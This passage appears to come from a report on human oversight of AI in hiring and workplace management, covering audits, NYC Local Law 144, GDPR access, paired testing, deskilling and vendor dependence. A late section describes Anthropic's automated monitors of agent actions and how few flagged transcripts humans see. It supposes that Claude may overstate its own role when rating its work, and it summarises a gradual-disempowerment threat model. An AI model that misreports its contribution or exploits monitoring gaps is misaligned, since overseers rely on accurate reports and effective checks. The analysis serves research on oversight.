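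More time helps a reviewer only if the records contain signs of the error. If 30 of the 50 wrongly flagged workers, like Ana, have scans that look just like a slow worker's, even a reviewer with unlimited time can find only the other 20. A reviewer who is more sceptical of the flags catches more errors, but also clears more workers who were flagged correctly. To catch more errors while overturning fewer correct flags, the reviewer needs information that separates wrongly flagged workers from slow ones, such as a list of who worked at the damaged-parcel bench.

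The workers themselves may be the quickest source of such information. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,000 cases would take a reviewer 500 hours. Suppose the employer instead asks all 1,000 people for their explanation before deciding, and 200 object, including 45 of the 50 flagged wrongly. The reviewer could spend an hour on each objection and finish in 200 hours. If she recognised 80% of those 45 errors, she could correct 36 instead of 15. Ana did not know that an update had removed a code, but she could have told her manager where she had been working.

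### Making review more effective

One way to reduce automation bias is to make the reviewer think before she sees the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared designs of this kind with a tool that showed its recommendation and an explanation. One of the designs asked people to make their own decision first. The designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked them less. An employer that chooses the tool its managers prefer might therefore pick one that makes them less careful.

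Explanations alone are less dependable. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but the effect depended on the type of explanation and the task's difficulty. The explanation "Low scan rate for three weeks" would have accurately described the reason for Ana's score without revealing that the score was wrong.

Employers also need to measure whether the review works. Laux points out that a company can hand an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box saying it has instructed her. Someone has to test her to find out whether she can apply the instructions, which he admits is slow and expensive. Counting overrides is a poor substitute for testing. The hurried reviewer overrode 34 recommendations, but more than half of those overrides were mistakes.

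The employer could get a better measure by mixing old cases with known errors into her work, as airport security tests its staff by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. If she catches 15 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between about 17% and 43%. The employer would have to make sure no planted case leads to a real dismissal. Repeating the test every year could also show whether reviewers lose skill as they rely on the software.

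Ali Shah, who leads work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, expects people will need AI to help oversee other AI, because systems now produce more information than a team can read. A second tool could point a reviewer to unusual cases. But if the second tool at Ana's warehouse also used only the scans, it would make the same mistake about the damaged-parcel bench, and the reviewer might trust the result more because two systems agreed.

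## Whether outsiders can find out what is wrong

Reviewers inside a company miss many of its software's errors, so courts, regulators and unions need ways to find them from outside. An auditor can examine the results for everyone the software evaluated. A worker or applicant can ask for her own data. A researcher can submit made-up cases to the software and examine its output.

### New York City's audit law

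In 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to Wright and colleagues (2024) in *Null Compliance*. Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The audit must compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with each other, and combinations such as black women with white men. It does not have to cover age, so it would not test the main claim in *Mobley v. Workday*. The law also does not cover dismissals, pay or scheduling.

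The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. While the city was drafting this definition, the research institute Data & Society (2023) warned that nearly every employer could use it to avoid an audit. A score that counts for 20% of a decision is covered if eight other factors count for 10% each, but a score that counts for 49% is not covered if the recruiter's opinion counts for 51%. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and applicants cannot see the weights.

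The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, and a vendor can arrange the audit of its own product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

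The employer must then publish a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. They can ask what type of data the tool collects, but the law gives them no right to see their own score. The law also does not require the employer to act on a bad audit result, although discrimination law still applies.

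### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's. The rule is a rule of thumb and doesn't account for how many people the ratio is based on. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, which fails, although selecting two more women would have made the rates equal. If a large employer selects 4,000 of 20,000 men and 3,400 of 20,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, which passes. Yet chance would almost never produce a gap that large, and 600 more women would have been selected at the men's rate.

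Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the score in the middle of the whole sample. In an example from the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the 16 Hispanic men, 12 score above the median, compared with 3 of the 12 Asian women, which gives a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish this figure and keep using the tool.

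This method can also miss a gap at the top of the ranking. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio is a perfect 1. But if the recruiter interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

### How pooling hides a fault

An auditor may pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. This can hide a problem at one of them:

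| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.50 |
| Pooled | 140 of 400 (35%) | 85 of 300 (28.3%) | 0.81 |

At Employer A, women have half the chance that men have. At Employer B, men do worse, with an impact ratio of 0.67 (20/30). Neither gap is likely to be random, but they partly cancel out when the data are pooled, and the combined ratio of 0.81 passes. Employer A can publish the pooled audit as long as it contributed its own data, even if the employers used the tool for different kinds of jobs.

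Pooling can still reveal a bias too slight to detect at any one employer, so an auditor could report both the pooled ratio and the ratio for every employer with enough applicants. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing firm Eticas, also list data requirements and impact ratios among the problems that other cities should address before copying the law.

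### How few employers posted an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tool. Among the 267 with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool is not covered, or might be ignoring the law. They call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, which is legal, but outsiders then have no figures on how the tools treat applicants elsewhere.

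The count may be somewhat low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers send by email. But a real applicant is unlikely to search harder than the students did. The sample was also mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. This could mean that the tools treat groups fairly equally, or that employers publish mainly favourable audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began. These accounts don't show how many audits are missing, but they make the published ratios poor evidence about tools without published audits.

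Employers have a reason not to publish a bad audit. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. That risk may have grown since December 2025, when New York State added disparate impact to its human rights law, although National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* says the change largely confirms what the state's courts were already doing. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive by requiring employers to send every audit to a public register and by setting the fine for hiding one above the likely cost of a lawsuit.

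### Weak enforcement and the changes of 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her department had received few complaints and no new resources to enforce the law, and that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination.

The State Comptroller audited the department and called its enforcement ineffective in December 2025. Auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore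 weak evidence of how many employers break the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some of them concerning the auditor's independence. The comparison does not cover employers that had published nothing.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do more than follow up on complaints. Wright and colleagues found, however, that we would expect no such evidence under this law whether or not employers comply. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

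The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more staff. In September 2026 he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In October, the department and two other city agencies said that relying on an algorithm does not excuse a company for breaking the law, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The new division could check audits properly, but the biggest case WilmerHale describes, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay.

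Not all other states have copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law instead requires notices that give the tool's name, purpose and data sources, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Samir could not learn from such a notice whether the tool is biased, but knowing the tool's name would help him find other people it had rejected.

### Who pays the auditor

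New York's rules forbid auditors to have a financial interest in a client, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad ratios may lose next year's contract to one more willing to pool the data or leave out an unfavorable period. The law allows both practices if the summary explains the data.

Wright and colleagues cite studies of air pollution in which outside auditors reported false figures. One study, by Duflo and colleagues (2013), tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment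 matters by itself. A city could try the same combination for audits of hiring tools by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors.

California's AB 1405 is more limited. It provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could make auditors with bad records easier to spot, but the company being audited would still choose and pay its auditor.

### What people can learn from their own data

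Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If it makes automated decisions about them that are covered by Article 22, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Samir could ask the insurer for his score. Ana could ask for her scans, and if the records include where each scan was made, they would show that she spent three weeks at the damaged-parcel bench.

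Six Uber drivers used this right to ask for their data and for information on how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to hand over specified data and give the drivers meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

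In a related case, four Uber drivers lost their accounts after the software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown any meaningful human involvement. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information, or the authority, to change the outcome. It mattered that the burden of proof was on Uber, because the drivers could not have known what its reviewers saw.

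In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

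Samir might learn from such an explanation that he scored 64, the cut-off was 70, and two years in a call centre would have given him 75. He would then know that the software had ignored his hotel work. Ana would learn more from her raw data, because knowing how many more scans she needed would not reveal the missing code.

One person's data also cannot reveal a difference between groups. To discover Employer A's ratio of 0.50, a union would need results from a large share of Employer A's 300 applicants, who don't know each other. In Illinois, however, workers may request records of how the employer selected, validated and monitored the tool, according to Legal 500. Those records might include a comparison of groups if the employer ever made one.

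### How the Digital Omnibus could narrow access

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The part that postponed the AI Act's duties for employment systems has passed, but the European Parliament is still discussing the data protection changes.

The proposal would give companies more grounds to refuse a request for data if the person wants it for something other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute, which is what many dismissed workers would want it for. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They conclude that the drivers would have found it harder to get the information and might have had to make narrower requests, challenge refusals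 or hire a lawyer.

The proposal would also change the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, a worker can argue that automation was not necessary because a person could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough to rule out the exception. Uber could then argue more easily that it needed automated fraud checks to carry out its contracts with drivers.

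The Commission defends the package as a simplification that will help European companies compete. It estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but this figure covers all the changes and does not separate out what employers would save on workers' requests. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment that might have weighed those savings against the loss of evidence.

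The study comes from an institute linked to the trade unions, and it predicts how courts would apply a text that Parliament may still change. A worker who loses access under the GDPR might still get the same records through an ordinary lawsuit, but she would have to sue before knowing whether they support her case.

### Testing with paired applications

Researchers can test for discrimination without anyone's permission by sending an employer pairs of applications that differ in a single detail. Suppose they send the insurer 400 pairs of CVs, identical except for the name, which suggests one of two ethnic groups. The insurer invites both applicants in 40 pairs and neither in 320. In the other 40 pairs, it invites only one applicant, who is from the first group 28 times and from the second 12 times. If names made no difference, these 40 pairs should split about evenly, and chance would produce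 a split at least this uneven only about once in 60 tests.

The researchers would have good evidence that names affect who gets an invitation. An audit of real applicants cannot easily provide this because real applicants differ in many other ways. But the researchers would need many pairs. With 50 pairs and the same rates, only about five would have different outcomes, too few to rule out chance.

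The test also cannot show whether the software or a recruiter caused the difference. A rejection within minutes suggests that software made the decision, but it does not show whether the software used a trained model or a simple knock-out rule. In its tests of consistency, Privacy International separated the software from the recruiter by posting its own job advertisements, so it could see the scores directly. However, this method tests the tool with the researchers' settings instead of a real employer's.

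Without access to the model, researchers can find only the faults they think to test for. If the insurer's software hides names, the 400 pairs may show no difference even though the software marks down employment gaps, which disadvantages mothers. The researchers could send another set of pairs that differ only in a gap, but they might never think to test the word "women's", which lowered ratings in Amazon's model. A paired test also doesn't measure whether people with high scores do the job better.

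Hiring technology is making such tests harder. Software that checks phone numbers and email addresses for fraud may reject fictitious applicants, and researchers cannot complete a 30-minute AI interview with only a CV. They could hire actors to give the same answers, but interviewing 400 pairs would take 400 hours, and the vendor may update its model before the test ends.

Nobody can send a fictitious worker to Ana's warehouse, but her colleagues could run a similar test by swapping workstations. If someone who usually scans 200 parcels an hour drops to 60 at the damaged-parcel bench and recovers after leaving it, and the same happens to the next person, the bench is causing the low score. They would need to see their own scores and have a manager willing to let them swap, but they wouldn't need access to the software.

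A regulator can collect this kind of evidence on a larger scale. DoorDash's settlement with New York City requires a system for delivery workers to send details of their trips to the city, and WilmerHale reports that the department's new data division will use it to look for violations. The city will then be able to compare many workers' records without relying on each worker to recognise a fault and complain.

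## What happens when the supervisor depends on the system

An outside investigator may prove that a system is faulty, but somebody in the organisation still has to correct it or switch it off. Doing so gets harder the more the organisation relies on the system. Managers may be out of practice at the work, the people who used to do it may have left, and the records that could reveal a fault may come from the system itself.

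### Stopping becomes expensive

On 11 December 2021, the American software company UKG noticed unusual activity in Kronos Private Cloud, a service that employers used to record hours, plan shifts and run payroll. The cause was ransomware, software that locks computers until the victim pays. UKG told customers to make other arrangements because restoring the service might take several weeks, according to H-ISAC (2021), a network through which health organisations share security warnings.

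The outage affected about 8 million employees, according to NPR's *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers*. In Santa Fe, New Mexico, most of the city's more than 1,500 employees recorded their hours on spreadsheets. SHRM reports that thousands of organisations had to improvise similarly while also calculating holiday pay and overtime for people covering for absent colleagues. The outage lasted over a month for many customers. UKG had restored core functions to everyone by 22 January, but customers still had to reconcile their data.

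These employers had no choice about stopping, but an employer that only suspects a fault can weigh the cost of stopping against the expected harm. Suppose that switching off the software at Ana's warehouse costs €20,000 a day because nobody has another way to assign the work. A manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the latest update is depriving staff of €50,000 a day in earned bonuses. The expected harm is €5,000 a day, so she leaves the software running while someone investigates. If the warehouse could switch to paper lists for €3,000 a day, she would stop the software on the same evidence.

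This assumes that the supervisor gives the workers' losses the same weight as the employer's. In practice, the employer may keep the system running even when a fault is likely, because stopping it would harm the employer, while the fault would harm the staff. A budget can create a similar dependence, as with Robodebt, where the planned savings left no money for officials to check each case.

### Whether people lose the skill

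The best measurements of skill loss after using AI come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

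Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without the tool.

The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they looked. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the two periods could still explain it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research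 on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study and called it an early signal.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. These results are still compatible with a lasting drop of up to about five percentage points.

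Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. If so, people would perform worst at the start of an outage and recover as it went on.

The trial also included seven less experienced doctors. They found growths in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 39.5% with it. After the AI was taken away, the rate was 36.3%, but when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they found no clear improvement on the original rate. Employers should therefore not assume that new managers will learn to judge work by watching software do it.

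Managers might lose more skill than doctors who use AI to examine the bowel. Those doctors still look at the bowel themselves, while a manager who receives a weekly score for each worker may stop watching the work.

### Whether the people are still there

An organisation can also lose the staff who could do the work without the system. In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked the company's divisions to raise their ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15% within about six months. If the number of other staff stays the same, that requires about 13% fewer managers (1 − 1/1.15). Jassy wanted less bureaucracy and did not present the cuts as a result of AI, so they are not evidence that software replaced managers. But such cuts leave the remaining managers less time to supervise the software.

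Suppose Ana's warehouse has 300 workers and 20 managers, who each spend ten hours a week watching the work and talking to staff, or 40 minutes per worker. If the warehouse keeps only ten managers because software now assigns the work, each worker gets 20 minutes. The managers are then less likely to learn that someone spent three weeks at the damaged-parcel bench. If the warehouse later has to stop using the software, ten managers must do the work that 20 used to do, and recruiting and training the other ten could take months.

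### Rejected applicants leave no results

Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. An employer's own figures can therefore look just as good however many suitable people its software rejects.

Suppose the insurance company that Samir applied to hires 100 people a year and 80 of them do well. An update then makes the software reject everyone without call-centre experience, including Samir. The insurer still has enough applicants to fill its 100 places, and its success rate is still 80%, even though it may be rejecting twice as many suitable people as before.

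Retraining can make the error permanent. The next version of the model will be trained on recruits who all came from call centres, so its data will contain no evidence that a hotel receptionist can do the job. An analyst who checks the model against the insurer's records will find no mistakes about receptionists, because the records don't include any.

Dismissals have the same problem. Suppose Ana's 49 colleagues scan 200 parcels an hour and the system records 60 for her, giving an average of 197. Once the warehouse dismisses her, the average rises to 200 until someone else is sent to the bench. A report on the software's results would show this as a gain in productivity.

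### Five employers and one model

When several employers use the same model, they also share its errors. Suppose Samir applies to five employers that each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting him. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject him is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If they all use one model that assesses him in the same way, it is 30%. For 1,000 applicants as good as Samir, the results would look like this:

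| | Five independent methods | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| People rejected by all five employers | about 2 | 300 |
| People accepted by all five employers | about 168 | 700 |

Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, so none of them would notice a change. Real cases usually fall between all employers sharing one model and all working independently. If three of the five employers share a model and the other two work independently, the chance of five rejections is 2.7%. Employers may also use different settings or requirements, which makes their errors less alike.

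In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that compete for the same candidates. They show that sharing an algorithm can also leave employers with worse staff, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own method. They call this reliance on one algorithm "monoculture", the farming term for growing a single crop.

In a simplified example of how this can happen, the insurer and a bank each need to hire one person, and chance decides which chooses first. The three applicants are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either employer. Each employer's recruiters rank them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order the other 20%. A shared tool ranks them correctly 87% of the time and in reverse order the other 13%.

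| Who ranks the applicants | Insurer's average hire | Bank's average hire | Chance that the best applicant gets neither job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each employer's own recruiters | 5.48 | 5.48 | 4% |
| The tool for the insurer, recruiters for the bank | 5.94 | 5.24 | 2.6% |
| The tool for both | 5.35 | 5.35 | 13% |

The insurer makes better hires with the tool whatever the bank does. The tool raises the value of the insurer's average hire from 5.48 to 5.94 if the bank uses recruiters, and from 5.24 to 5.35 if the bank uses the tool. The same is true for the bank, so both adopt it and end up with worse hires (5.35) than when neither had it (5.48). When the tool underrates the best applicant, both employers pass her over, whereas separate recruiters give her a second chance.

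Later work suggests that the total loss is usually limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms can rationally choose whether to share a tool, the harm can only be modest. In the example above, the average value of a hire falls by only about 2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice. It finds no grave risk to overall welfare in that market but leaves other models of hiring open.

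*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that when employers share a ranking algorithm, overall results can improve greatly if they take their competitors into account instead of simply following the ranking. For example, an employer that expects its competitors to pursue the top ten candidates might interview some ranked lower.

These replies answer the concern about total welfare better than the concern about individuals. In the example with five employers, the same 300 people receive all the rejections, and a good average result does not help them. A shared vendor can also fail all its customers at once. According to The Stack, Kronos had claimed that half of the 1,000 largest American companies by revenue used its products, although the 2021 attack hit only part of its business.

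### AI that checks AI

An organisation with too few people to check its software may use more software to check it. If a system wrongly flags 50 workers and a second system misses 20% of these errors, ten errors remain. A third system that also misses 20% leaves about two if its misses are independent of the second system's, but all ten if it misses the same ones.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its dependence on its own AI model, Claude. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

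In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic also expects the figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

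The ratings could be wrong in either direction. Claude might overstate its own role, perhaps because models can favour writing like their own, or miss what people contributed in unrecorded conversations. A constant error would affect the 26% figure more than the rise since February, provided the same model rated both months the same way. Anthropic could check by having staff rate a random 300 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. If staff put 15% of those tasks at AL4, the margin of error would be about four points either way, small enough to show that their ratings differed from Claude's.

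Anthropic also relies on automated monitors to check Claude's work. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, were working on its main internal platform at any one time. One monitor checks each action before it is taken, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

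People therefore see only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and software chooses which ones. The low number of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses problems. To find out, people would have to read some transcripts that no monitor had flagged, much as a recruiter has to open some applications that the tool ranked low.

Faster AI also makes human checks seem slower. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If a piece of software takes eight hours to write and two to review, the review is 20% of the total time. If AI cuts the writing to 48 minutes, the review becomes 71% of the total, although it takes no longer than before. A company in a hurry will then save the most time by cutting the review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and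 colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would show, among other things, whether oversight is keeping up with automated research.

### Whether institutions still need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry about dependence from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore put pressure on an institution by withholding what it needs, even where their formal rights are weak.

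If AI does more of this work, companies and governments can ignore people more easily. Companies may adopt AI simply because their competitors do, and states may adopt it to save money or keep up with other states. This can happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose so much influence that they cannot recover it, and regard that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

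The same argument applies on a smaller scale in workplaces. Suppose a strike at Ana's warehouse now costs the employer €40,000 a day. If machines and software could do 90% of the work without the strikers, it would cost €4,000. The union would have the same legal right to strike but much less bargaining power. Such a change would weaken supervision by workers more than other kinds, because it often depends on this power. A works council would still have its right to approve monitoring unless the law changed.

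*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. A pause in progress would give institutions time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think that regulation, international coordination and new research could prevent the outcome.

Another objection is that institutions already serve many people whose work they do not need. Pensioners receive pensions and healthcare long after they stop working. Supporters of the argument can reply that pensioners vote and have relatives who work, and that governments might treat them worse if nobody's work mattered. The example still shows that laws and elections can protect people without economic power, so the outcome depends on how well those protections last. We cannot yet test how well they would last, because no society has run mostly without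 human labour.

### Deciding some cases without the system

Reading a random sample of low-ranked applications gives a rough idea of how many good applicants a tool misses. An employer learns more by interviewing everyone in the sample, whatever the software advises. If the insurer interviews 300 of the 9,000 people its tool rejects in a year and 24 prove suitable, the tool probably rejects between about 440 and 1,000 suitable people a year. Hiring a few of the 24 would also show how they perform in the job.

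The exploring model that Li and colleagues tested may never pick someone whom it confidently underrates, but a random sample includes such people too.

The 300 interviews might take 300 hours, which a large employer can spare more easily than a small one. Small employers could pool their results if they use the same tool for similar jobs. Random choice is also less suitable for dismissals, because nobody should lose a job at random. An employer could instead pick a tenth of the proposed dismissals at random and have a manager decide those cases on her own evidence, without seeing the score.

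Comparing people's performance with and without a tool can exaggerate its benefit if they do worse without it because they have become used to it. In the Polish study, after the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, but they had found them in 28.4% before they used it. Before introducing the software, an employer should therefore measure how well its managers decide.

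A few unaided cases may not be enough to preserve skill either. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their results on those examinations still got worse. If AI caused the decline, a manager who makes only one decision in ten without the software might also lose skill, since they would have even less practice.

### Practising without the system

A fallback is a way to keep working when the system is off. After the Kronos attack, SHRM's *UKG Hack Disrupts Scheduling and Payroll for Thousands of Employers* warned that logging hours by hand might be employers' only option. Employers can prepare a fallback by keeping a recent copy of rotas, hours and pay rates outside the vendor's system, and by practising the manual process.

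Ana's warehouse could switch its software off for one ordinary shift every three months. If managers took six hours to assign the work the first time and two hours a year later, switching it off would have become less disruptive, and a manager who suspected a fault would have less reason to delay doing so. The exercise would also reveal problems that go unnoticed on a normal day, such as a shift leader who cannot tell whether someone is working well without looking at the score. However, the warehouse would lose some output, and managers may be tempted to cancel the exercise in busy periods, when a real outage would do the most damage.

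Hiring needs a different fallback because people often cannot read all the applications. If 1,000 people apply, the insurer could draw 200 applications at random and read those in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. Samir's application would then have only a one-in-five chance of being read, but so would everyone else's, and no fault in the software could affect the draw.

### Leaving the vendor

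Exit terms in the contract make it easier to replace a faulty system. They could let the employer export its data in a form other software can use, keep the old system running while it tests a new one, and leave without a penalty if an update fails the employer's tests. The employer also needs the records behind past decisions. Without them, nobody may be able to reconstruct the score of a worker who appeals after the switch.

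Changing vendors won't necessarily end dependence on the underlying model. Greenhouse and Talenteria both use technology from OpenAI, so an employer that moved from one to the other might keep some of the same errors. The employer could test for this before switching by running a few hundred old applications through both products. If the second product rejects nearly all the suitable applicants the first one rejected, switching will do little to make the employer more independent.

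Exit terms are also of little use to an employer that has no fallback. If a new system takes six months to install and the warehouse cannot operate for a day without software, the employer will probably keep using the faulty system for those six months.

### A supervisor with its own data and budget

A supervisor who relies on the organisation for information, even one with good access, can examine only what the organisation provides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic exercised its right to remove non-public information, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers.

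METR could still publish its main conclusions, disagree with Anthropic, and disclose that the company had removed evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models in use in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of METR's evidence. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams.

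In a warehouse, a separate source of data can be simple. The works council could ask 20 randomly chosen workers a week to write down where they worked and what held them up. Over the three weeks Ana spent at the damaged-parcel bench, this would produce 60 short reports that did not come from the scanners. If two or three mentioned the bench, the council could compare those reports with the scores. The sample might miss a bench with only one or two workers, so the council should also let anyone report a problem.

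Collecting more data can become another form of monitoring. The works council could limit this by withholding the workers' names from the employer and deleting the reports after a few months.

The supervisor's budget should not depend on the manager who runs the software, because that manager could cut it after a critical report. An agreement between the employer and the works council could fix the budget for several years and let the supervisor choose its own experts. If the budget also covered a few days of working from paper lists, the supervisor could have the system stopped while someone looked for a fault.
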